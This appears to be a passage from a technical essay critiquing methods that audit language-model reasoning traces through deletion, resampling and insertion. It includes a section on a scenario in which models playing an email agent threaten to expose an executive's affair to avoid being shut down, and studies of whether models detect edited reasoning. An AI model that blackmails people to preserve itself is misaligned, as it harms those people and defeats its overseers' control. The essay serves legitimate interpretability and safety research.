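Steps 3 and 4 both contain a 12, so deleting any one step still leaves a 12 in the think block. The answer is therefore overdetermined within the trace, and an auditor who deletes one step at a time would conclude that no step matters. If she deletes steps 3 and 4 together, no 12 is left, and the model gives its original answer only 60% of the time, by the invented match rates given earlier.

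### From single steps to sufficient subsets

The same thing happens in real traces. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested gpt-oss-20b, three R1-Distill models and OLMo-3-7B-Think on competition mathematics. In one experiment, they deleted a single sentence, replaced it with filler of the same length, paraphrased it, or replaced its internal states with averages from unrelated traces, leaving the rest of the trace in place.

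In the vast majority of cases, none of these edits meaningfully changed how often the model answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, and their choice of problems supports that explanation. They kept only problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five without its trace, so it could rarely have answered from the question alone. The edits did change the model's internal states at later sentences, and deletion changed them more than paraphrase did. The model therefore processed the deletion even though its answer stayed the same.

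In one of their published traces, gpt-oss-20b was asked for the smallest product of two numbers from the set −7, −5, −1, 1 and 3. The trace is short, but it contains the answer, −21, eleven times.

Nikankin and colleagues therefore looked for small subsets of sentences that are enough for the correct answer. They call a subset sufficient if at least four of five sampled answers are correct. Sufficiency alone would be too easy to satisfy, since the sentence "The answer is 12" is sufficient by itself. They added a second condition, attainability, which requires the subset to be text that the model could plausibly have written after the question:

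$$\text{attainability}(T)=1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(T)-\mathrm{PPL}(\text{full trace})}{\mathrm{PPL}(\text{bare answer})-\mathrm{PPL}(\text{full trace})}$$

Here PPL is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. If the full trace had a perplexity of 2, the bare answer 12 and the subset 3, the subset's attainability would be 0.9. The researchers required at least 0.8. The search then went as follows:

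1. Delete every sentence that gives the answer away, either because it states the answer or because it is sufficient by itself.
2. Find the shortest opening part of the remaining trace that meets both conditions.
3. Discard the sentences in that part with little influence on the answer, using gradients to measure influence.
4. Try deleting each remaining sentence, starting with the least influential, and restore it if either condition fails.

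The surviving subset contained 18–31% of the sentences in the opening part, depending on the model and benchmark. For gpt-oss-20b on the larger benchmark, that is roughly 14 sentences from a trace of about 96.

The surviving sentences may not be the steps that produced the answer. When sentences were deleted in random order, the surviving subsets were nearly as small, at 22–33%. For OLMo-3 on the larger benchmark, they were smaller than those found with gradients, contrary to the paper's claim that gradients consistently do best. The most likely explanation is that many different subsets are sufficient, and the order of deletion determines which one survives. In the pens trace, an auditor who deletes step 3 first can then delete steps 1 and 2 and end up with step 4 alone. If she deletes step 4 first, she can end up with step 3 alone. Neither result shows which of the two steps the model used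 when it first answered.

Nikankin and colleagues would have excluded the pens trace because steps 3 and 4 reveal the answer, and steps 1 and 2 alone yield it too rarely. They excluded many real traces for the same reason. On the larger benchmark, each of the three R1-Distill models had correct and necessary traces for between 2,169 and 3,014 problems. Only a third of those traces remained sufficient without the sentences that reveal the answer, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-20b. So in most of the R1-Distill traces, the forced answer relied on some sentence that revealed it. The small subsets come from the remaining traces.

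Reading the trace is a poor way to predict which sentences can be deleted. Given the problem and the whole trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified sentences as removable or not with at most 60% accuracy, when guessing would score 50%. A classifier trained on the reasoning model's internal states reached about 80%. Part of the difference may arise because Gemini was instructed to treat a sentence as essential if a later one logically depends on it. "18 pens make 6 groups" is essential in that sense, but the reasoning model can do without it because step 3 already contains the 6.

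### Deleting a mistake from a translation trace

Deleting a step that contains an error is a more practical use of the method, since it should improve the answer. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) tests this with Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, which translated 100 English sentences into each of seven languages. In one trace, Qwen3-8B translated a chick's down into Spanish as "plumilla", which means a pen nib, and the mistake appeared in its final translation.

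GPT-5.2 searched the traces for such errors, and the researchers kept those that it flagged in at least three of five passes. They then compared three edits:

- **Hedge.** Put "Possibly, but this should be verified against the source" before the sentence with the error.
- **Delete.** Remove that sentence and keep the rest.
- **Delete and re-reason.** Remove that sentence and everything after it, then let the model write a new ending to the trace.

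The table shows the share of flagged errors that each edit resolved in the translation.

| Target language | Qwen, hedge (%) | Qwen, delete (%) | Qwen, re-reason (%) | Ministral, hedge (%) | Ministral, delete (%) | Ministral, re-reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.3 | 3.4 | 50.3 | 41.4 | 50.9 | 68.9 |
| Spanish | 0.0 | 6.1 | 51.2 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 70.3 |
| French | 6.0 | 6.7 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 55.5 | 65.0 |
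| Japanese | 4.5 | 6.5 | 50.5 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 51.9 |
| Chinese | 1.1 | 6.4 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 66.7 |

Bao and Carpuat take the results as a sign of limited faithfulness, and for Qwen3-8B they infer that the translation doesn't depend strongly on individual steps. That is probably right, but it doesn't mean that the model ignored its trace. Replacing the whole trace with one written to lead to a reference translation resolved 72–84% of Qwen's errors in these five languages. Single deletions probably failed partly because the traces were, again, redundant. Qwen's traces averaged 39 sentences, and a translation trace often contains drafts of the whole sentence. Deleting the sentence where the model picks "plumilla" does little good if a later draft uses the word.

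However, these were not edits to a think block. For hedging and deletion, the researchers switched thinking off and put the edited trace in the user's message, with an instruction to use it. Only re-reasoning used the model's own reasoning format. It also had an advantage unrelated to deletion, because the researchers told the model that the trace had contained a problematic step and described the problem. The 50–62% for Qwen therefore can't be credited to regeneration alone. A fair comparison would give the model the same description with the shortened trace.

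Ministral's high rates for hedging are suspicious because a mild warning before a sentence resolved nearly as many errors as deleting the sentence. Moving the trace into a new prompt may have changed many of the translations by itself, and the published results don't include a resolution rate for an unedited trace replayed in the same way. This matters less for Qwen3-8B, where hedging resolved at most 6% of the errors, so the new prompt probably had little effect.

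Some of the deleted sentences were not mistakes either, and deleting a correct sentence can't repair a translation. Bilingual annotators confirmed 93% of the flagged errors in a sample of Urdu translations, but only half of those in Spanish. Urdu should therefore be the best test, but its recorded rates of resolved errors are hard to believe. Replacing Qwen's whole trace reportedly resolved only 1 of 399 errors, even though it raised the average COMET score, an automatic measure of translation quality, by 0.11, which is a large improvement. Qwen's rates for Cantonese are also near zero, so I left both languages out of the table.

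Re-reasoning also made the translations worse on average. COMET scores fell by less than 0.02 in every language for Qwen3-8B, and by 0.07–0.20 for Ministral. Regenerating the rest of a trace discards its correct steps along with the error, and the new steps can contain errors too.

### Keeping only the last line

The conclusion of a trace is the most obvious place for repeated content, and *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* tests how much of a trace's value is there. It uses questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require combining facts from several passages. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro experiment described earlier supplied the trace in a separate call, but for the Qwen3 models the researchers put the stored trace in the model's own think block, closed the block and asked for a short answer. The Qwen3 experiments are therefore true think-block edits.

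Besides removing the trace entirely, they deleted a random half of its lines, kept only the final line, kept everything except the final line, or substituted an unrelated trace of similar length. The unrelated trace is a control for losing any text at all, rather than this text in particular. Random deletion is harder to interpret because it keeps the final line about half the time, so its result averages over two very different cases.

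For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only the final line of the trace gave accuracy within 2.0 percentage points of the full trace on both benchmarks. Deleting only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. The final line is almost sufficient, and the lines above it can't fully replace it. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that R1-Distill traces stopped working once the giveaway sentences were deleted.

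The trace may add little here beyond selecting the relevant facts. A summary of similar length, made by extracting sentences from the relevant passages, came within 1.5 points of the trace on HotpotQA and beat it by 2.2 to 2.7 points on MuSiQue. The traces can also be so short that a single line is a large part of the trace. Those from Qwen3-14B averaged 68 tokens in another test in the paper. The result may not carry over to mathematics traces with a hundred sentences.

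Changing the conclusion has a much larger effect than deleting it. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage made 40–64% of previously correct answers wrong across four sizes of Qwen3. In 28–42% of the edited cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer.

The paper's main experiment shows that deletion can miss this kind of reliance altogether. The researchers changed a fact in a passage, such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and had the model write a trace from the edited version. Then they restored the original passage and asked for the answer. They did this with the trace in the think block and, in a separate call, with the trace before the passages.

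| gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA | Trace in the think block | Trace in a separate call |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by deleting the trace (points) | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Answers that follow the passage when the trace contradicts it (%) | 24.0 | 78.0 |

The deletion test gives the same result in both setups, yet the model usually followed the outdated trace in one and the passage in the other. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B show the same pattern. For those two models, most of the difference comes from whether the trace or the passages appear last, and less from the think block itself. Deleting a trace measures how well the model can answer without it, which is weak evidence of how far the model will defer to the trace when another source disagrees.

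### Content that comes back

Regenerating the rest of the trace has the opposite problem from keeping it, because the model can write the deleted content again. Suppose an auditor resamples step 1 of the pens trace, and the model writes "Each group costs £2" and then "There are 6 groups". Under counterfactual importance, this counts as a rollout without step 1, because the new first sentence has a different meaning. But the second sentence restores the count of 6 groups, and the answer is still 12.

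Macar and colleagues measure this tendency with a score they call resilience:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence most similar in meaning to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the score, cut just before that sentence and let the model continue from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

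In the pens example, the first continuation states again that there are 6 groups, so the resilience of step 1 rises to 1 and the auditor cuts the trace again, just before "There are 6 groups". If the model then works out the price of a single pen instead, the deleted content has not returned, and the final resilience of step 1 is 1.

Resilience depends partly on a sentence's position, because a sentence near the end of a trace has less text after it in which its content can reappear. Content with a low resilience score may still be important, since a model may need to write something only once.

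The companion measure, counterfactual++ importance, requires the content to be absent from the whole later trace. With $S_i$ as the original sentence and $T_j$ as the sentence at position $j$ of the new trace, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i:\ T_j\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Counterfactual importance applies the condition only at position $i$.

### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

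Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's 2025 work on "agentic misalignment". The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. Emails in the inbox show that the firm will wipe Alex at 5pm, that only the new technology chief, Kyle, can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him.

To test whether sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" cause the blackmail, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open models (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528) and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. One language model classified the sentences by function, and a judge model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

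Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about 1 to 4 rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that form a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose Kyle, had higher importance. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are more after-the-fact rationalizations than causes.

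These tiny values are below the chance level that the formula in the last section gives for a sentence with no effect. This suggests that the estimates involve smoothing, or that outcomes varied very little between rollouts. So the comparison between types of sentence is more informative than the values themselves.

The labelling method makes the low score more convincing. The researchers told the labelling model to give the self-preservation label priority over all others, even for plans that emphasize survival. The category may therefore include some plans, which should have raised its score.

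### Selecting on what happens later

Counterfactual++ importance has a serious weakness when the sentence states a plan. The model is much more likely to blackmail Kyle in rollouts where a plan to do so returns later in the trace. An auditor who keeps only the rollouts where the plan never returns will therefore keep mostly rollouts without blackmail, even if the original sentence had no effect.

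Suppose the model blackmails Kyle in 80 of 100 rollouts when a planning sentence stays, and also in 80 of 100 when a different sentence replaces it. These invented counts show what the filter does to the second group:

| Rollouts after replacing the sentence | Blackmail | No blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 20 |
| The plan returns later | 76 | 2 |
| The plan never returns | 4 | 18 |

Replacing the sentence made no difference, but the blackmail rate is 18% among the rollouts the researcher keeps, compared with 80% originally. The divergence from the original rate is 0.88 nats, which would make the sentence look decisive. A drug trial would make the same mistake if it dropped every untreated patient who later recovered.

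The resilience procedure can avoid some of this bias. If the auditor always cuts at the first sentence that brings the plan back and lets the model write another, she doesn't have to discard rollouts. This tests a model that can never write the plan, which is a legitimate intervention. But the published algorithm cuts at the most similar sentence, which may not be the first, so an earlier version of the plan can stay in the text. The definition of counterfactual++ importance then excludes that rollout.

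Even a perfect version of the procedure would show only that blackmail depends on the model planning it somewhere in the trace. A model prevented from writing anything like "threaten to expose the affair" will rarely send the threat, because that sentence is nearly the decision itself. This would not show that the plan at position $i$ mattered, since the model might have formed the same plan two sentences later.

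The paper's appendix doesn't correct for this selection, but it does report ordinary counterfactual importance, which doesn't depend on later text. By that measure, all types of sentence, including plans, score about the same. Macar and colleagues explain this by the model's habit of restating deleted content, which hides the effect of removing it once. Selection would produce the same pattern, so the higher score for plans is weak evidence that individual planning sentences matter. A better comparison would apply the filter to both groups, keeping only rollouts where the plan doesn't appear after position $i$, whether or not the original sentence stayed.

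In the other test, the researchers inserted self-preservation sentences at various points in the traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. This test doesn't select on later text, so it supports the finding that such sentences have little effect. The evidence is weaker if the model was already likely to blackmail Kyle in those traces, because another sentence about survival couldn't have raised the rate much.

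The selection problem weakens the self-preservation result much less. If rollouts that end in blackmail also tend to mention survival, the filter would remove more of those rollouts and make survival sentences look more important than they are, but their score is still close to zero.

But deleting every mention of survival from the trace may not remove a motive to survive, because the prompt is still in the context and can influence the decision directly. It describes the planned wipe in detail and tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues accept that their result isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in these models. Testing the motive would mean editing the prompt, for example by cancelling the wipe while leaving the evidence of the affair in the inbox.

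## Edits the model would not have written, or notices

When a researcher inserts a sentence about survival and the blackmail rate stays the same, the idea may have no influence on the decision, or the model may have ignored the sentence because it didn't fit the surrounding text. This ambiguity affects any test that puts someone else's words into a think block. Researchers have studied it by comparing sentences from another source with sentences the model wrote itself, and by asking models whether someone has edited a trace.

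### On-policy and off-policy text

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text given everything before it. An off-policy edit uses text the model would not plausibly write at that point, such as a sentence written by the researcher or taken from another context. Even a sentence the model wrote itself can be off-policy in another trace. "Each group costs £2" is on-policy after step 1 of the pens trace, but off-policy if a researcher copies it into the same model's trace about train times.

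The model's own probabilities give a rough measure. For an inserted sentence with tokens $s_1,\dots,s_n$, placed after the prompt $P$ and the first $i$ sentences of the trace $C_i$, the average log probability per token is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln \Pr(s_j\mid P,C_i,s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})$$

A strongly negative value means that the model would rarely write the sentence there, but the value alone isn't enough to tell why. The sentence may be false, like "18 pens make 5 groups", or written in an unusual style, like "The pens, being eighteen in number, constitute six groups".

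If the model discounts an off-policy sentence, its answer stays the same, and an auditor can underestimate how much the trace matters. The auditor can also overestimate the trace's importance, because unfamiliar text can disrupt the model's reasoning and change the answer for reasons unrelated to what the sentence means. The early paraphrase added no error but lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's score by about 18 points, probably through this kind of disruption.

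A planted mistake is nearly always off-policy for a model that would not make it, and it stands out more the better the model is at the task. Larger models recover more often, which may be partly because they can spot the edit more easily.

### Foreign and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues tested the difference directly in a blackmail scenario and a whistleblowing scenario. They added short sentences that might deter the model, each with one of six meanings: an alternative option, consequences, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause, or a question about the current approach. The sentences came from four places:

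- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- They took some from other models' traces.
- They took some from the same model's other traces.
- They had the model write the rest. At the chosen position, they sampled a batch of candidates and kept those whose embeddings were close to the intended meaning.

Only the last kind is on-policy. The researchers used the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace, and random positions gave similar results.

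The three kinds of foreign sentence had effects near zero on the final decision, even those from the same model's other traces, which the model had written itself. The resampled sentences had larger effects, more consistently in the intended direction, and eliminated the unwanted behaviour for some targets.

The researchers also classified the 128 characters on either side of each sentence by whether the model continued as if nothing had happened, acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan, or changed its plan.

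| Source of the sentence | Plan shift, blackmail (%) | Plan shift, whistleblowing (%) | Acknowledged, blackmail (%) | Acknowledged, whistleblowing (%) | No effect, blackmail (%) | No effect, whistleblowing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 67.4 | 87.4 | 21.1 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| Handwritten | 64.7 | 78.5 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 24.5 | 14.0 |
| Other models | 64.2 | 70.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 25.7 |
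| Same model, other traces | 62.0 | 77.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |

These local results don't match the final decisions very well. In the blackmail scenario, foreign sentences changed the model's plan in 62–65% of cases, compared with 67% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues write that models often ignore foreign sentences or quickly overwrite them. Ignoring them can't explain much of the mismatch, because the model reacted in some way to about three quarters of the foreign sentences in this scenario. It must either have returned to its earlier plan later, or have changed to a plan that made blackmail no less likely.

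One of the published examples shows the second possibility. The model's reasoning is about the passcode Kyle needs to start the wipe. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the reasoning turns to Kyle's affair and the option of alerting others to it. This counts as a plan shift, although it brings the model closer to using the affair against him.

The labels are also noisy. The paper gives the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" as an example of no effect and again as an example of a plan shift, although the preceding text is the same and only the model's continuation differs. A trace often changes direction without an edit, and the table has no row for unedited text, so much of the 62–67% could be the rate without edits.

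The local pattern was different on mathematics problems, where handwritten sentences changed the plan in 64.7% of cases and resampled ones in 55.1%. Resampled sentences were also the most likely to have no effect (32.3%). The advantage of on-policy text in the blackmail scenario therefore does not hold for all edited traces. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

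### What else a resampled sentence brings in

Resampled sentences may work better than stock expressions of doubt because they add specific details to the intended meaning. The model writes each one for a particular place in its trace and can refer to the people and plans it has just mentioned.

The published examples support this, with some uncertainty about which sentence came from where. *Thought Branches* lists four examples for each meaning without stating their sources. Several of them reappear with labels in a later table, and the order of the sources seems to be the same throughout. On that reading, these are the handwritten and resampled versions:

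| Intended meaning | Handwritten | Resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | "Wait, let me think about this more carefully." | "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess." |
| Alternative | "Let me consider a different approach." | "Another angle: The board's new," |
| Doubt | "Actually, I'm not sure about this." | "Not sure." |
| Ethics | "But I should consider the ethical implications." | "But is that ethical?" |

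The resampled "pause" proposes a plan to ask for a delay, which is a peaceful alternative to blackmail, while the handwritten one only tells the model to think. The resampled "alternative" also goes further than intended, because it begins a specific argument about the board. An embedding filter would let both resampled versions through because they are close to the intended meaning, even though they add to it.

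For doubt and ethics, the two versions have about equally little content. Macar and colleagues report that resampling consistently did better across the categories, so extra content is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But each category contains many sentences, and some resampled ones do have specific content. For example, the resampled doubt "However, that's speculative" dismisses a particular idea.

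Another experiment in the paper weakens the explanation that foreign sentences fail because their wording is improbable. The researchers gave a language-model agent access to log probabilities to help it write more likely sentences, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. They conclude that matching the model's own distribution matters more than raw token probability. The result also fits the simpler explanation that the agent's sentences lacked the specific content of the resampled ones.

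To separate wording from content, a researcher could have another model reword each resampled sentence while keeping its meaning. If a rewording such as "Perhaps propose postponing the wipe" deters blackmail as well as the original, the plan causes the effect. If the effect disappears, the model is responding to the wording. She could also cut the resampled sentences down to only the doubt they express and check whether they still deter blackmail.

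On-policy text does not always have an effect, either. The inserted self-preservation sentences from the last section had no effect whether they were foreign or resampled, so unfamiliar wording can't explain that result.

### Why the planted line about Einstein worked

Off-policy sentences, meaning ones the model would not have written itself, can still affect its answer. The handwritten line that told models to leave Einstein off a list was as unlike their own writing as anything in *Thought Branches*, yet lines like it removed the expected item from most lists.

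The most obvious difference is that the Einstein line specifies what the model should leave out, whereas "I'm not sure about this" doesn't specify what is in doubt or what to do instead. The planted conclusions in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues also specified an outcome, and models often followed them too.

The surrounding text also differs. Hao and colleagues put their line at the start of the think block, before the model had written anything that conflicted with it. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers inserted sentences partway through traces they had chosen because those traces ended in blackmail, and the prompt gave the model many reasons to resist the wipe. A model can also drop Einstein from a list without affecting the rest of the task, but to give up blackmail it has to find another response to the emails.

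Inserting a handwritten sentence such as "I must not threaten Kyle" at the same positions in the blackmail traces would distinguish between these explanations. If the blackmail rate fell sharply, the weak results for foreign sentences would be mostly due to their vagueness. If it didn't, the position and the pressure of the scenario would be better explanations.

### Whether open models notice edits

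A model that notices an edit might change its behaviour in response, and the experiment would then measure its reaction to tampering. Napa and colleagues tested how well gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking detect edits to their traces on questions from GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025. They edited a random half of the traces and warned the models about possible edits. In early experiments without the warning, the models detected edits no better than chance, so the researchers dropped that condition.

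The researchers asked for the model's verdict at two points. In one condition, the model received a finished trace and gave its verdict in the answer stage. In the other, it received the first half of a trace, wrote the rest, and had to point out any edit while still reasoning. In a separate test, they told the model what kind of edit they had made and asked which step the edit affected.

| Edit | Detecting that there was an edit | Finding the step (MMLU-Pro) |
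|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant step | Better than for other edits, still modest | 42.5–89.5% correct |
| Delete one step | Not tested | Low single digits |
| Delete the last half | Mostly not distinguishable from chance on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro | Not tested |
| Paraphrase one step | Not tested | Low single digits |
| Paraphrase the text supplied | Near chance, sometimes below | Not tested |
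| Replace with another model's trace | Near chance, sometimes below | Not tested |

An irrelevant step is easy to detect. When the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the previous one, detection accuracy fell well below 50%, the score a model would get by guessing or by always replying that nothing had changed. A score that low suggests that the models flagged unedited traces more often than edited ones, or that missing verdicts counted as errors.

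"Near chance" accuracy does not rule out some detection. With about 200 questions, accuracy has to reach roughly 57% before it differs significantly from 50%. A model that never raised a false alarm could score 57% by flagging one edited trace in seven. Even that low detection rate matters to an auditor whose edit changes only a tenth of the answers.

The models were about equally good at detecting edits to their own traces and to other models' traces. Napa and colleagues conclude that detection relies on a general ability to spot odd reasoning, and they call their results strong evidence against this kind of self-awareness. But with 200 questions per condition, the study could easily miss a difference of less than about ten points.

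A model's failure to detect a replaced trace also does not show that the trace had no effect on it. When Paul and colleagues swapped in another model's reasoning, the measured effect on ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers changed a good deal, but they did not ask ChatGPT whether it had noticed the swap.

The audits in earlier sections mostly use edits that argue for a different answer, and models may notice these more often. Napa and colleagues found only one earlier study of detection, an informal one on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The models rarely flagged edits but were more likely to notice ones that contradicted instructions or affected a decision. Deleting or paraphrasing a step usually does neither, so the near-chance scores are more reassuring for deletion tests than for planted mistakes.

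### Detecting an edit and resisting it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *CASE*, measured detection and resistance separately in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model detects an edit if it recognizes, when asked, that someone else supplied the text. It resists an edit if its final answer moves away from what the inserted text supports, whether or not it detects the edit.

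They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as knitting a scarf or folding origami, and kept only the questions where the model chose the same option in all seven phrasings. Then they opened a think block, inserted reasoning that favoured one option but broke off mid-sentence, and let the model finish. In a follow-up turn, they asked the model who had written its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They also inserted text in ordinary replies and earlier turns, but those experiments are less relevant to tests of a reasoning trace.

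Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 are the three tested models with open weights. None of them is a dedicated reasoning model, so the results are indirect evidence about real think blocks. All three detected almost none of the insertions. They mostly followed the inserted text, but resisted it far more often when it opposed their usual choice than when it supported it. Across all insertion points, opposition multiplied the odds of resistance by 17 for Gemma and by about 8 for the other two. A model can therefore return to its original answer without any sign that it recognized the edit.

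The models' failure to detect edits was not always fixed. The researchers had another model rewrite the inserted text in absurd styles and measured how often each model denied writing it.

| Model | Pirate dialect (%) | Capitals and exclamation marks (%) | Cute internet speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3 | 1.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-coder | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

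Gemma can disown text if it is strange enough, but the other two models almost never did. Wang and colleagues note that extreme styles may also lead a model to play a role, so these rates are not directly comparable with the main results.

Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, was much better at detecting edits. For reasoning that opposed its usual choice, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on edited and unedited text) was 67.6%. It raised no false alarms, so it must have flagged about 35% of the edits. It resisted 48.6% of the edits. Wang and colleagues report the percentages of edits that were detected but not resisted, and resisted but not detected. The percentages for both and neither can be found by subtraction.

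| Claude Opus 4.5 | Followed the inserted reasoning | Resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the edit | 11% | 24% |
| Didn't flag the edit | 40% | 25% |

In half of the runs where the model resisted the edit, it did not flag the edit. An auditor who tried to exclude reactions to tampering by keeping only unflagged runs would still include many in which the model returned to its original answer without saying why.

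These figures may not apply to genuine think blocks. The closed models don't accept prefilled hidden reasoning, so the researchers wrote a visible imitation of a think block in the reply. When Opus explained why it thought such text was foreign, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible thinking tag, which it rarely uses for casual questions. But the tag can't be the only cue, because the published example of an unedited reply in this condition also has a visible thinking block, and Opus had no false alarms in the main test. Opus's explanation, like a reasoning trace, may therefore be incomplete.

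Detection and resistance also depend on different properties of the text. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its position, the odds that Opus would detect it rose nearly fivefold, while resistance hardly changed. When the text opposed the model's usual choice instead of supporting it, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 32, but the odds of detection rose by a factor of only 1.7. Unfamiliar style mainly makes an edit easier to detect, while resistance seems to come mostly from the model's existing preference, which corresponds to the direct path from question to answer in the causal graph.

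The gap between resistance and detection was even wider on questions about ethics and power-seeking. Opus resisted 86.8% of the opposing reasoning, but its balanced accuracy at detecting inserted text fell to 52.7%. It often objected to the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. If an auditor plants a harmful plan in a trace, the model will probably reject the plan but still believe it wrote it.

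When the researchers had Opus write the inserted text itself, with five of its unedited replies as examples, detection of edited reasoning fell from 34% to 6%, while resistance fell by less. Warning the model in advance raised both detection and resistance, so an auditor should not ask about tampering in the same run she uses to measure the answer.

Models rarely bring up tampering unprompted. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant reply in a conversation and asked 14 models to continue. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. The replaced text was an earlier reply, not a trace, but the result suggests that a model's silence about an edit doesn't prove it failed to notice.

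### Checks for an edited trace

An auditor can measure how much of an effect comes from foreign text as such. Suppose she places a sentence at the start of the pens trace and counts the answers from 100 rollouts. These figures are invented:

| Inserted sentence | Answer 12 | Answer 10 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| "In total the pens form 6 groups" | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| "In total the pens come in 4 colours" | 86 | 0 | 14 |
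| "In total the pens form 5 groups" | 62 | 26 | 12 |

The false count removes 34 of the original answers. The correct count, a same-direction edit that is just as foreign but supports the original answer, removes 6. This edit may hide some of the disruption from inserting foreign text, because it also helps the model reach 12. The neutral sentence about colours gives no such help and removes 10. If the effects of inserting foreign text and of its content roughly add, the false sentence's content accounts for 24 to 28 of the lost answers, which agrees with the 26 times the model answered 10.

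An on-policy replacement checks for the opposite error, that the model discounted the sentence because it would not have written it. The auditor samples single sentences from the same point until the model writes one with the meaning she wants. If it does so with probability $q$, she needs about $3/q$ samples for a 95% chance of finding one, or 3,000 samples for a mistake that the model makes once in a thousand. Single sentences take little compute to sample, but a strong model may never miscount the groups. In that case, she could test a misreading it sometimes makes, such as taking £2 as the price of one pen, which implies an answer of 36. She should also read the sentences she keeps, in case they also introduce another plan.

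As with planted mistakes, the auditor should check the continuation for explicit corrections, which show that the model read the edit and rejected it. General expressions of doubt are less informative because they also become more common after a correct step is inserted, so the auditor should count them after the same-direction and neutral edits too.

The researcher also has to read the answer that follows the trace. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the inserted reasoning favours knitting a scarf. Opus completes the sentence in favour of yarn, closes the think block, and rejects knitting only in the answer, where it recommends origami. In about a third of the cases where Opus resisted inserted reasoning, the language model that judged the continuations found no acknowledgement of the inserted position.
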